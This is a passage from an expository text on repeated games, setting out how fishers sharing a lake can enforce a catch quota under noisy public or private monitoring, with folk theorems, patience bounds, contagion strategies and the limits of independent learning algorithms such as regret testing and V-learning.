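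Suppose instead that the harbour posts a separate count for each fisher's ground, which is bad with probability 0.1 if that fisher complied and 0.4 if it violated. The fishers can then transfer value without money. They set aside a few future rounds in which they take turns holding a licence to exceed the quota. In such a round the licensed fisher gets 11 fish and the other gets 8. If the count for fisher 2's ground is bad, fisher 2 gives one of its licences to fisher 1, so fisher 2 loses 3 fish and fisher 1 gains 3. Deterrence requires a loss of 3.33, so a fisher should give up slightly more than one licence, on average, for each bad count.

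When both fishers comply, bad counts are equally likely on either ground, so licences pass back and forth and favour neither fisher on average. The only loss is that together they catch 19 in a licensed round instead of 20. If they license one round in ten, each averages 9.95. The more patient they are, the smaller the share of rounds they need to license, because they still value licences far in the future.

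Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved the general result that if signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's well enough, patient players can get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. The central condition is that for any two players, no deviation by one gives the signals the same probabilities as a deviation by the other. The theorem relies on two rank conditions, which concern the rank of a matrix that lists the probability of each signal after each action.

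| Condition | In words | One shared count | One count per ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual full rank | No combination of a fisher's other actions gives the signals the same probabilities as the action in question | Holds | Holds |
| Pairwise full rank | This is true of both fishers, and the changes that one can cause in the signals differ from those the other can cause | Fails | Holds |

A yes-or-no signal cannot satisfy the pairwise condition, because the signal needs at least three possible values to distinguish compliance, a violation by fisher 1 and a violation by fisher 2.

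*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) uses a weaker version of the pairwise condition that makes its purpose easier to see. There must be a way to score the signals so that the average score when both fishers comply lies between the averages when fisher 1 deviates and those when fisher 2 deviates. With separate counts, the fishers can score +1 for a bad count on ground 1 and −1 for a bad count on ground 2. The average score is then 0 if both comply, 0.3 if fisher 1 violates and −0.3 if fisher 2 violates. This score can be used as a schedule of payments from fisher 1 to fisher 2. With one shared count, no such score exists, because a violation by either fisher shifts the count in the same direction.

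Agents can sometimes make violations attributable by changing the rule. Suppose the weak shared count, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, is bad half the time when both fishers violate. Joint punishment was useless here. But if the fishers take turns holding a licence to overfish, only the unlicensed fisher can break the rule in each round, so a bad count is evidence against that fisher alone. That fisher can then lose a little over three future licences for each bad count. Very patient fishers can get close to 9.5 each in this way, although half of the overfishing continues under licence.

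### How much patience a weak signal requires

The rank conditions require only that deviations differ in their effect on the signals, however slightly. A violation that changes the probability of a bad count by one in a million meets them as fully as one that changes it by 0.3. The theorem covers both cases by assuming that players are as patient as necessary.

Sugaya and Wolitzky asked how patient that is. They proved that in any equilibrium, for any deviation by any player,

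gain from deviating ≤ √( γ/(1 − γ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

All three quantities are averages over the whole game. Detectability here is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how strongly the deviation changes the signal probabilities. For a signal that is either good or bad, it equals (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), which is 1 for the stronger fish count and about 0.048 for the weaker one. With the weaker count, γ/(1 − γ) must therefore be 21 times as large to permit the same incentives.

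The variance term extends the lesson of Green and Porter to every other scheme. If both fishers complied in every round forever, their expected payoffs would never vary, the right-hand side would be 0, and nothing would deter either fisher from violating to gain 1. Deterrence therefore requires at least one fisher's expected payoff to vary with the signals, so perfect compliance is impossible when signals are noisy, even if attribution is perfect.

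The square root comes from the same statistics as detecting violations from catches. A player with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Suppose its partners review its record once in that time. Luck alone makes the number of bad signals vary in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the longer the review period, the less likely one violation is to change the result. More patience makes the review matter more to the player but reduces each round's effect on the result. If a violation shifts the signal probabilities by a tenth as much, players must look about a hundred times as far ahead.

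Sugaya and Wolitzky analyze a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Everyone sees a separate report on each player's action. If reports are right 60% of the time and γ = 0.9, the bound limits the players to an average payoff of 0.87. If reports are right only 51% of the time, γ must be about 0.999 for the bound to allow the same average.

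The bound holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator sees all the signals and tells the players what to do, so players cannot escape it by sharing evidence better. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. The players can reach almost any payoffs above those of the one-round equilibrium if each player has its own public signal, detectability is large enough compared with 1 − γ, and no signal is too rare.

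The condition known to be necessary for near-full cooperation is much weaker than the one known to be sufficient. In a version of the same game with very frequent moves, the players can get within 0.1 of full cooperation only if detectability divided by 1 − γ is at least 2, but the proof that they can do so requires a ratio of about 339. The theory is a good guide to how the required patience grows as signals get weaker, but a poor guide to whether a particular group of agents is patient enough.

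### Many agents and one signal

In a large group, each agent has little effect on a shared signal, but this matters only when the signal is noisy. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives the example of a noiseless public alarm that goes off if anybody defects. Any player can set it off by defecting, however many others there are, so a single yes-or-no signal can deter defection in a group of any size.

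Independent mistakes by the players change this completely. Suppose 100 fishers share a lake. A fisher that tries to comply exceeds the quota by accident in 10% of rounds, while one that ignores the quota exceeds it in 40%. The harbour posts only the number of overruns, and everyone overfishes for a while if it reaches a threshold. As before, each fisher gains 1 by violating, and everybody gets 9 if there is no enforcement. The formula from the two-fisher case still applies.

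| Overruns that trigger punishment | Chance per round if all comply | Likelihood ratio L | Loss needed per fisher | Payoff from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 1.09 | 25 fish | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.36 | 1,400 fish | 7.2 |
| 40 | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 2.01 | 340 trillion fish | 9.01 |

With a low threshold, one fisher hardly affects whether the alarm goes off, and innocent fishers suffer constant punishment. Raising the threshold makes an alarm better evidence but also extremely rare, so the punishment has to be enormous. The lowest threshold at which the scheme beats no enforcement is 40, and there it works only if the fishers care about catches tens of quadrillions of rounds away.

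Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this is a general feature of collective punishment. If everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together and each player's actions are subject to independent noise, 1/(1 − γ) must grow exponentially with the number of players. They say this is, in practice, an impossibility theorem for large groups.

Punishing individuals helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if the signal is an aggregate. The 2026 paper measures the signal's information by its channel capacity C, the most it can reduce uncertainty, on average, about what the players did. With N players, cooperation fails if (1 − γ)N/C is large. If the signal can take only a fixed number of values, C has a fixed ceiling, so cooperation requires 1/(1 − γ) to grow at least in proportion to N. With ten times as many fishers, each would have to look at least ten times as far ahead. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the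 market price in an oligopoly and the level of exploitation of a shared resource as examples of this kind of signal. The result concerns the average player, so a few players in a large group may still have strong reasons to comply.

Observing every agent separately is not always enough to enforce a norm. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) considers one large player who observes the actions of many small players with noise. Earlier work had assumed that the large player could see only an aggregate of those actions. The paper finds that the small players still become negligible when each is observed individually, if the large player has only a limited number of actions to choose from. For example, a harbour master might have a rough estimate of every fisher's catch but be able only to open or close the whole lake. One fisher's record almost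 never decides between the two, so no fisher has much reason to worry about its own.

Large groups that enforce rules tend to monitor and punish members individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. It monitors each member's sales, and it can search a violator's premises, impound the syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize the farm. Its members don't seem to comply out of fear of starting a price war. Rating systems on online platforms also provide a separate signal for each participant, so the total information grows with the group, and larger groups don't need more patient members.

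A group with limited capacity for monitoring can audit its members at random, so that in each round each player's outcome independently becomes public with a small probability. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient players can cooperate under such audits if (1 − γ)N log N / C is small. This condition differs from their necessary condition only by the factor log N, so no other use of the same amount of information could do much better.

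Targeted incentives can still fail if some agents will never comply. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies large populations in which some players may take the same action whatever happens. If that action always earns more than the population average, cooperation breaks down even though the others can reward and punish individuals. For example, a large group cannot fund a public good voluntarily if some members never contribute, even if it pays rewards to those who do. It can succeed if it can punish the non-contributors directly. The fishers' only sanction is to overfish, and on their lake a violator catches more than a fisher that complies, whatever the others do.

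## Punishing when each agent has different evidence

Fishers that read a shared count agree on when punishment is due, but those that see only their own records do not. Suppose the harbour stops posting counts and each fisher takes a private sonar reading of the other's ground. The sonar gives an alarm with probability 0.1 if the other fisher complied and 0.9 if it violated. A fisher would have to average its own catches over about 41 rounds to get an alarm this accurate.

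If both fishers comply and their false alarms are independent, the readings in a round have these probabilities:

| | Fisher 2 gets no alarm | Fisher 2 gets an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher 1 gets no alarm | 81% | 9% |
| Fisher 1 gets an alarm | 9% | 1% |

At least one fisher gets an alarm in 19% of rounds, and in about 95% of those rounds the other fisher gets none. Suppose each fisher responds to an alarm by overfishing for two rounds as punishment. When fisher 1 gets a false alarm, it punishes a partner that has done nothing wrong and doesn't know that punishment is due. Fisher 2's sonar will probably detect the overfishing, so fisher 2 will punish fisher 1 in turn. The two can keep triggering each other's punishments long after the false alarm. With a shared count, they would at least start and stop punishing together.

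### Why punish a false alarm?

There is a deeper problem, because a fisher that gets an alarm may have no reason to act on it.

1. Suppose the threat of punishment works, so that each fisher strictly prefers to comply as long as its sonar is quiet.
2. Fisher 1 gets an alarm. It expects fisher 2 to have complied, so it concludes that the alarm is false.
3. The alarm tells fisher 1 nothing about fisher 2's reading, because the errors are independent. Fisher 1 therefore expects fisher 2 to do exactly what it would have expected without the alarm.
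4. Since its expectations are the same, its best choice is also the same, which is to comply. It doesn't punish.
5. Fisher 2 can work this out too, so it has nothing to fear from violating.

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel also respond to what they know are false alarms, but each expects the others to start a price war. Fisher 1 has no such expectation of fisher 2, but it would have one if their errors were correlated, for instance because the same storm disturbed both readings. An alarm would then mean that fisher 2 had probably received one too.

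One solution is to make alarms informative by having fishers sometimes violate on purpose. If each fisher starts out as a constant violator with probability 0.1, a first alarm raises the probability that the partner is a violator to 50%, and punishing the partner may be worthwhile. But if the first reading is quiet and the second is an alarm, the probability returns to 10%. The fisher must also allow for the chance that its partner is compliant but has begun to punish after a false alarm of its own. According to *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011), economists have made this approach work in the two-player prisoner's dilemma when signals are almost perfect.

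### Almost agreeing

The fishers could try to restore agreement by sending messages. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows that this can fail even if nearly every message arrives.

Suppose a distant fishing ground takes two boats to fish. If both fishers go, each gains 2 if there are fish and loses 1 if there are none. A fisher who goes alone loses 3, and one who stays home gets 0. The ground has fish with probability 0.4, and only fisher 1 learns whether it does. If it does, fisher 1's computer sends a message, fisher 2's computer confirms it, fisher 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

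If there are no fish, fisher 1 stays at home. A fisher 2 that has received no message thinks that there are probably no fish, so it stays too. If fisher 1 knows there are fish but has received no confirmation, either its own message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case fisher 2 stays at home. A fisher loses more by going alone than it gains by going together, so fisher 1 stays. The same argument applies to a fisher 2 that has received one message, to a fisher 1 that has received one confirmation, and so on, so the fishers never go, even after a hundred confirmations.

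Near-agreement can still be useful. Hörner and Olszewski proved folk theorems in 2006 and 2009 for repeated games in which private signals are almost perfect or almost public. Sugaya explains that players in these games can be confident that everyone has seen the same thing. Players lose that confidence when signals are less accurate or less similar, so economists needed other methods for those games.

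### Strategies that make beliefs irrelevant

One method is to design strategies that don't depend on a player's beliefs about the other's evidence. In *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005) call an equilibrium belief-free if, after every history, each player's plan is a best response whatever the other player has seen.

The sonar example has a simple equilibrium of this kind. Each fisher is in one of two modes. In generous mode it complies, and after an alarm it switches to harsh mode with some probability. In harsh mode it overfishes, and after a quiet reading it switches back with the same probability. At γ = 0.9, the right probability is about 18.5%.

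The present value of fisher 1's future catches then depends only on fisher 2's current mode. It is 98.75 if fisher 2 is generous and 91.25 if fisher 2 is harsh, a difference of 7.5. If fisher 1 violates, it gains 1 now and makes an alarm 80 percentage points more likely. This raises the chance that fisher 2 will be harsh in the next round by about 14.8 percentage points, whichever mode fisher 2 is in now. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.148 × 7.5 = 1, which exactly cancels the gain.

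Fisher 1 is therefore always indifferent between complying and violating. It is willing to punish after an alarm even if it is sure the alarm was false, because punishing does not reduce its payoff. The discounted average catch is 9.875 each if both start in generous mode. In the long run, however, each fisher spends half its rounds overfishing. A more forgiving version, in which a harsh fisher sometimes switches back even after an alarm, does better in the long run but requires more patience.

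This design needs accurate signals. If the sonar detected only 40% of violations, a quiet reading would be weak evidence of compliance. To make fisher 1 willing to comply, a harsh fisher 2 would have to reward quiet readings so much that fisher 1 would average 11 a round. That is more than the 9.67 it would get from a generous partner, so the harsh mode would not be a punishment.

In 2002, Piccione and, separately, Ely and Välimäki proved that belief-free strategies give a version of the folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma when signals are almost perfect. Matsushima later extended this result to independent signals that are only slightly informative. Ely and colleagues explain that he added a review phase, in which players gather evidence over many rounds before they respond to it. But they show that belief-free strategies cannot produce a folk theorem in most games other than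 the prisoner's dilemma, even as the noise disappears.

Belief-free equilibria are also useful for agents with different designers, because the agents don't always have to follow the same equilibrium. In each round, a belief-free equilibrium has a set of actions that are optimal whatever has happened so far. Ely and colleagues prove that if two belief-free equilibria have the same sets in every round, one player can follow the first and the other player the second, and the result is still an equilibrium.

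The approach relies on each fisher being indifferent, and this is also its weakness. An indifferent fisher has no reason to violate the norm, but it has no reason to punish either. If taking a sonar reading used even a little fuel, neither fisher would take one.

### Making private evidence public

If players can talk, they can make their private signals public by announcing what they saw. In 1998, Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems for games with public communication. Strategies in these theorems depend only on the announcements, so everyone agrees on whether punishment is due.

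The difficulty is getting players to report honestly. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) ensure that a report never affects the payoff of the player who makes it, a solution they credit to these 1998 papers. Suppose three fishers share a lake and hold licences to exceed the quota in certain rounds, as in the earlier example. Fisher 3 monitors fisher 1. If fisher 3 reports an alarm, fisher 1 must give a licence to fisher 2. Fisher 3 loses the same amount of fish whether fisher 1 or fisher 2 uses the licence, so it has no reason to lie. Fisher 2 would gain from accusing fisher 1, but it isn't asked to report on fisher 1. With only two fishers, there is no neutral witness, and a transfer from the accused to the accuser would reward false reports.

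Kandori and Matsushima use transfers of this kind, while Compte uses better statistical tests, which make punishment so rare that it reduces payoffs only slightly.

Reporters in these schemes do equally well whatever they report, so again they have no strict incentive to be honest. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024) argue that economists have paid too little attention to how robust these equilibria are. They identify conditions for a folk theorem in which players strictly prefer to follow the equilibrium.

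Communication also reduces how much the signals must reveal. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) requires only individual full rank, without the pairwise condition, if the threat is a return to an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the fishery, this threat is mutual overfishing.

*Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) gives the result closest to the case of agents that see only their own rewards. In its model, each player in a network affects only its neighbours' payoffs and sees its own payoff but not its neighbours' actions. When players can communicate and any single player's deviation affects its neighbours' payoffs, the folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same set of neighbours.

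Suppose fishers work grounds around a circular lake, and each affects only the fishers on either side. A fisher who suffers a loss cannot tell from their own record which neighbour caused it, but the culprit can sometimes be identified by combining victims' reports. If there are five fishers, and fishers 1 and 3 both report losses, the reports point to fisher 2, the only one next to both. If there are four, fisher 4 is also next to both, so the same reports cannot show whether fisher 2 or fisher 4 was responsible.

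Communication is not always possible. Sugaya gives the example of firms that antitrust law bars from talking to one another. He also cites Hörner and Olszewski's objection that announcements bring back the public information these models were meant to do without.

### Cooperation without talking

It was an open question for many years whether patient players could do as well without announcements or nearly perfect signals. Sugaya's 2011 working paper answers yes for any number of players, and Sugaya (2022), under the same title, gives the published theorem for two. The 2011 version makes three main assumptions:

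- Players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.
- Each player's signal can take enough different values. At least twice the total number of actions available to all players is sufficient, which is eight in the fishery, though the proof needs only six. A yes-or-no alarm has too few values, but a catch measured in fish has plenty.
- The signal probabilities are generic, which excludes only exceptional cases.

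Under these assumptions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs strictly inside the range that the folk theorem covers, without communication or a shared random device.

The proof divides the game into long phases. At the start of each phase, a player chooses between a strategy that is generous to another player and one that is harsh, and both are optimal for it whatever the others have seen. During the phase, players have to work out what the others probably know. They also send messages through their actions. For example, a fisher could overfish for many rounds to signal that it has chosen the harsh strategy, and the other fisher would infer this from its own noisy readings. At the end of the phase, players also use their actions to report what they saw.

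These results show that private evidence alone does not rule out enforcement, but they are far from a design for learning agents because the strategies are very complicated. The main text of Sugaya's working paper covers only a special case, the two-player prisoner's dilemma with communication, and the full construction takes another 38 sections in a supplement.

The strategies also require detailed knowledge of the game. Even in the simple sonar example, the fishers need to know the payoffs, the discount factor and both alarm rates to calculate the 18.5%. If fisher 2 switched modes with probability 15% instead, fisher 1 would do best to violate in every round. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) relax part of this requirement in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*. Their players don't know the true state of the world at first but learn it from private signals, and the folk theorem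 holds for almost all signal distributions. The players must still understand what their signals mean and coordinate on one of many equilibria.

Finally, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on incentives still applies, so weak evidence requires very patient players.

### Enforcement among strangers

So far, the same players have met in every round. Now suppose that ten fishers form five random pairs each round, and each pair shares a pond with the same payoffs as in the original two-fisher table. Fishers see what their current partner does but never learn who that partner is, so a victim cannot punish the culprit directly.

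Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that such a community can still sustain cooperation. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes the strategy. Each player complies until it takes part in a pairing in which anyone violates, then violates against everyone forever. One violation therefore spreads like an infection. In this run, fisher 1 violates in the first round:

| Round | Pairs in which someone violates | Infected fishers afterwards |
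|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1–5, 2–8 | 1, 2, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–5, 8–10 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 |
| 4 | 1–4, 2–7, 3–5, 6–8, 9–10 | all ten |

Fisher 1 catches 11, 11, 9 and 11 in these rounds, then 9 in every round after that. On average, the infection takes 4.7 rounds to reach everyone. A fisher that starts violating and never stops therefore loses overall if γ is above about 0.79, compared with 0.5 when two fishers meet every round.

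As before, victims may not want to punish. After the first round, fisher 2 knows that at most a few others have been infected. If it complies, it slows the infection and has more time to profit from fishers that still comply. In this example it prefers to punish by violating, because it gains 1 at once and loses at most about 0.73 later from the faster spread. But if a violation earned only 0.2 extra and lowered the victim's payoff by 1.2, a very patient fisher 2 would gain 0.2 by punishing and lose about 0.44, so it would rather not punish.

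Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that an agent loses enough by complying against a violator. With the smaller gain of 0.2, the victim's catch would have to fall to about 6.7 or lower. In a large population, an infected fisher rarely meets another infected one at first, so the loss from such a meeting has to be very large to matter. Pei considers the loss required in large populations implausible.

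Ellison improved on this in 1994 by softening the punishment. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and with some probability it triggers an amnesty that returns all players to compliance. Frequent amnesties make victims less worried about spreading the infection, but if they are too frequent, the punishment no longer deters the first violation. Ellison chose the frequency that leaves a healthy player indifferent between complying and violating. An infected player then prefers to violate, because infecting one more person makes less difference when others are already infected. In the fishery with the smaller gain and γ = 0.95, an amnesty should follow nearly half of all rounds.

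Players can also do without the random number by treating the game as several separate games played in turn. With thirteen games, a fisher cheated in round 1 would punish only in rounds 14, 27, 40 and so on. Each game then has a discount factor of 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51, which in this example is low enough for victims to punish and just high enough to deter violations.

Even this works only because overfishing itself benefits the agent that does it. By contrast, a buyer that receives poor goods from one seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next seller if that seller is honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) extend contagion to such games by delaying the punishment. Pei explains that a cheated buyer waits until it expects many others to have been cheated too, when refusing to trust is in its own interest. This requires a large community as well as patient players.

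### When some agents never comply

Kandori's version of contagion breaks down after a single accidental violation. Ellison recognised that his amnesties let a community recover from rare accidents, but not from agents that violate in every round.

In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study this problem in games where a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. They assume that some "bad" players always defect and that nobody knows exactly how many there are. A normal player that starts to defect makes the population look as if it contained one more bad player. If the number of bad players is uncertain enough, this hardly changes what the others see, so they respond almost as they would have anyway. Defecting is then better than cooperating for every player, however patient.

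Suppose 1,000 fishers form random pairs, and each has a 5% chance of being someone who always violates the norm. One extra violator changes the probability of any collective response by at most about 6 percentage points. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound then implies that the average catch cannot exceed about 9.2 in any equilibrium, compared with 9 if everyone violates. With ten fishers, the bound rules nothing out. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that communities could avoid the problem by splitting into smaller groups, though they would lose some of the benefits of trading widely.

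Players who know their partners' identities can punish individuals, but this may not be enough to deter violations. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky consider players who recognise one another but rarely meet the same partner twice. Deterrence therefore requires third parties to learn who committed a violation. If players can communicate only through their actions, each action carries just one bit of information, such as "comply" or "violate". Information about N players then takes on the order of N rounds to spread, which is too slow if players don't look that far ahead.

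Conversation solves this problem. Each player keeps a blacklist of those it believes have cheated a normal player, shares the list with every partner before they act, and defects only against players on it. The number of players who know about a violation roughly doubles each round at first, so everyone learns of it in a time proportional to log N. For 1,000 players, log₂ N is about 10. But a general warning that someone has cheated is not enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the number of possible messages has to grow exponentially with the population, enough to describe the individual reputations of a sizeable share of its members.

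The simple blacklist is only approximately an equilibrium. A player could be blacklisted for punishing someone, though listing only players who break the norm with a compliant partner prevents this. A harder problem is that a player who learns that almost everyone is bad has little future cooperation to protect, so it would rather cheat the few remaining normal players. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's exact equilibrium, players therefore cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are normal, and they excuse those who defect because they failed to learn this.

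In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, bad players cannot cooperate but otherwise have the same preferences as other players, and they choose their messages to get others to cooperate with them. Sugaya and Wolitzky call them selfish but not malevolent, and say the results would be harder to prove if bad players tried to do as much harm as possible.

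## What independent learners can and cannot learn

The folk theorems show that patient players can enforce a norm if they know the game and follow the right strategies. At first, an independent learner does neither. It learns only from its own record and treats the other agents as part of its environment, so it starts without knowing the payoffs, how reliable its evidence is, or even how many other agents there are. Learning theory gives little reason to expect such agents to reach an equilibrium in which they keep a norm. Some simulated sellers seem to have reached one, although economists disagree about whether they learned to punish.

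### Learning while the others learn

A reinforcement learner averages over its experience to estimate the reward from each action. This works well if the environment stays the same, but an environment that contains other learners keeps changing, which researchers call non-stationarity.

Suppose fisher 1 complies for 500 rounds while fisher 2 happens to comply too. Fisher 1 then violates for 500 rounds, but by then fisher 2 has drifted into violating as well. Fisher 1 averages 10 in the first period and 9 in the second, so complying seems to earn 1 more, although violating actually earns 1 more whatever fisher 2 does. If fisher 2 had violated first and then complied, fisher 1 would have averaged 8 by complying and 11 by violating, and would have overestimated the gain from violating by a factor of three.

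Drift also makes violations harder to detect. If fisher 2 was already violating in half the rounds when fisher 1 began to learn, fisher 1 will learn to expect a normal catch of 9 instead of 10.

Learners usually cope with drift by forgetting. After each round, the agent replaces its estimate with (1 − α) times the old estimate plus α times the latest catch, where α is the learning rate. Once it has run for a while, this estimate is as accurate as a plain average over (2 − α)/α rounds. With α = 0.15, that is about 12 rounds, far fewer than the 68 that fisher 1 needs. To match 68 rounds, α must be about 0.03, and each catch then takes more than 20 rounds to lose half its weight in the estimate. A fisher that forgets fast enough to keep up with a changing partner may therefore average over too few rounds to notice that the partner is cheating.

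### Exploration looks like violation

A learner also has to try actions that seem inferior, because it could be wrong about them. A common method is to act at random with a small probability. If ten agents each do this 5% of the time, about 40% of rounds contain at least one random action (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In the fishery, half of the random actions comply with the quota, so about 22% of rounds contain at least one accidental violation even if every fisher otherwise complies.

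Accidental violations caused by exploration matter little if everyone can see who did what. A constant violator breaks the quota in 97.5% of rounds and an exploring complier in 2.5%, so a single violation is evidence that an agent is a constant violator, with a likelihood ratio of 39. But accidental violations badly degrade shared signals, including Sugaya and Wolitzky's noiseless alarm, which goes off whenever any agent violates.

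| Fishers | Alarm rate if all try to comply | Alarm rate with one constant violator | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 98% | 20 |
| 10 | 22% | 98% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 92% | 99.8% | 1.1 |

Harsh punishments also work poorly. Two exploring fishers that use grim trigger keep the quota for about 20 rounds on average before an accident permanently ends their cooperation.

If punishment is slow, an agent can also learn the wrong thing from exploration. Suppose fisher 1 starts to overfish when its average over the last 68 rounds falls below 9. A single random violation earns fisher 2 an extra fish and lowers that average by only 0.03, so it almost never changes what fisher 1 does. To discover the consequences of persistent cheating, fisher 2 would have to violate for dozens of consecutive rounds, and the chance of 68 random violations in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹. Designers usually reduce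 exploration over time, which removes the false alarms but also stops the agents from finding out what happens to violators.

### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that, even without noise, no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule always leads to an equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if the way a player adjusts its strategy doesn't depend on the other players' payoff functions. It may depend on the player's own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies.

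One of their examples has three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. A small change in player 3's payoffs gives a new game. In its only equilibrium, player 1 uses its first action 51% of the time and the others still use theirs 50% of the time.
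2. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must come to rest there, so in the new game player 1 doesn't adjust when the three are at 51%, 50% and 50%.
3. Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs. It therefore doesn't adjust at 51%, 50% and 50% in the original game either, although it should be at 50%.
4. The same is true of the other two players. Nobody corrects their own small errors, and the mathematics of such systems then implies that some small disturbances do not die away.

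An uncoupled rule could not be tailored to the sonar equilibrium described earlier either, because fisher 2 has to match its switching probability to fisher 1's payoffs, and an uncoupled rule does not use other agents' payoffs.

The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but uncoupled rules can still succeed in particular kinds of games. Hart and Mas-Colell mention games that players can solve by discarding any action that is always worse than another. The one-round fishery is such a game, and its solution is for both fishers to violate the norm.

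Learners can also escape the theorem by searching at random. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe a method that uses only a player's own payoffs. The player doesn't see its opponent's actions and needn't know that it has an opponent. It does the following:

1. It chooses a strategy, such as "always comply", and uses it for a long block of rounds.
2. In a small share of these rounds, picked at random, it takes a random action instead.
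3. At the end of the block, it compares its average payoff from the strategy with its average payoff from each random action.
4. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, it picks a new strategy at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Foster and Young prove that if both players in a finite two-player game follow this method with suitable settings, their play is close to an equilibrium of the one-round game almost all the time in the long run. Germano and Lugosi extend the approach to games with more players. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that uncoupled players can find an equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember a little of the past. If an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises, remembering two rounds is enough.

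In the fishery, regret testing leads to overfishing. A fisher that complies finds that its random violations earned 1 more than complying, so it looks for a new strategy. A fisher that violates finds nothing better and keeps violating. With a tolerance of 0.5, a complying fisher needs about 270 random violations per block to keep each kind of error near 5%. If it acts at random in 5% of rounds, a block lasts almost 11,000 rounds.

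To find an enforcement strategy by this kind of search, the fishers would have to try out whole plans for responding to evidence. If a plan specifies whether to comply after each possible sequence of five yes-or-no alarms, it has 32 entries, so each fisher has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible plans. The fishers also can't tell when they have reached an equilibrium, because they don't know each other's payoffs. They may leave it by accident, and the proof shows only that leaving takes much longer than arriving. The test shows a fisher that its strategy has stopped working, but not whether the cause is a cheating neighbour or a change in the fish.

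### Why low regret favours violation

Agents can instead aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned from the best fixed action, assuming the others had acted as they did. If every agent's average regret approaches zero, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a policy of its own. The stricter correlated equilibrium requires that no agent gain by departing even after seeing its own part of the plan. Uncoupled learners can reach both kinds, and many efficient algorithms achieve low regret in one-round games.

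But a fisher must almost stop complying to keep its regret low. Each round in which it complies adds 1 to its regret, because violating would have earned 1 more against the same action by its partner. The measure takes the partner's behaviour as given, so it ignores the punishment that a violation would have triggered. By this standard, a fisher that complies because it correctly expects retaliation looks like a poor learner.

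### V-learning

Most environments have states that change over time, which makes learning harder. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, developed an algorithm for this case that needs neither the other agents' actions nor their rewards. Play takes place in episodes of H steps. For every step and state, an agent keeps an estimate V of the reward it can still expect, a count t of its visits and a policy for choosing actions. After acting in state s, it receives a reward r, sees the next state s′ and makes two updates:

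1. It moves its estimate towards what it has just experienced,

   V(s) ← (1 − αₜ)V(s) + αₜ(r + V′(s′) + βₜ),

   where V′ is its estimate for the next step, αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) is the learning rate and βₜ is a bonus that encourages it to explore. It also caps V(s) at the most it could possibly earn in the remaining steps.
2. It makes the action it took more or less likely in that state, depending on r + V′(s′). For this, it uses a bandit algorithm with low regret even if the payoffs change in an arbitrary way, so it can cope with other agents that are learning too.

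Many other methods estimate a value for every combination of the agents' actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, that is ten billion combinations per state. V-learning keeps one value per state and step, so the number of episodes it needs hardly depends on the number of agents. With S states, H steps per episode and at most A actions per agent, it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium to within an error of ε in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes A times as many. For ten steps, 100 states, ten actions and a tolerated error of 1 out of a maximum reward of 10, the formula for the coarse version gives 100 million episodes.

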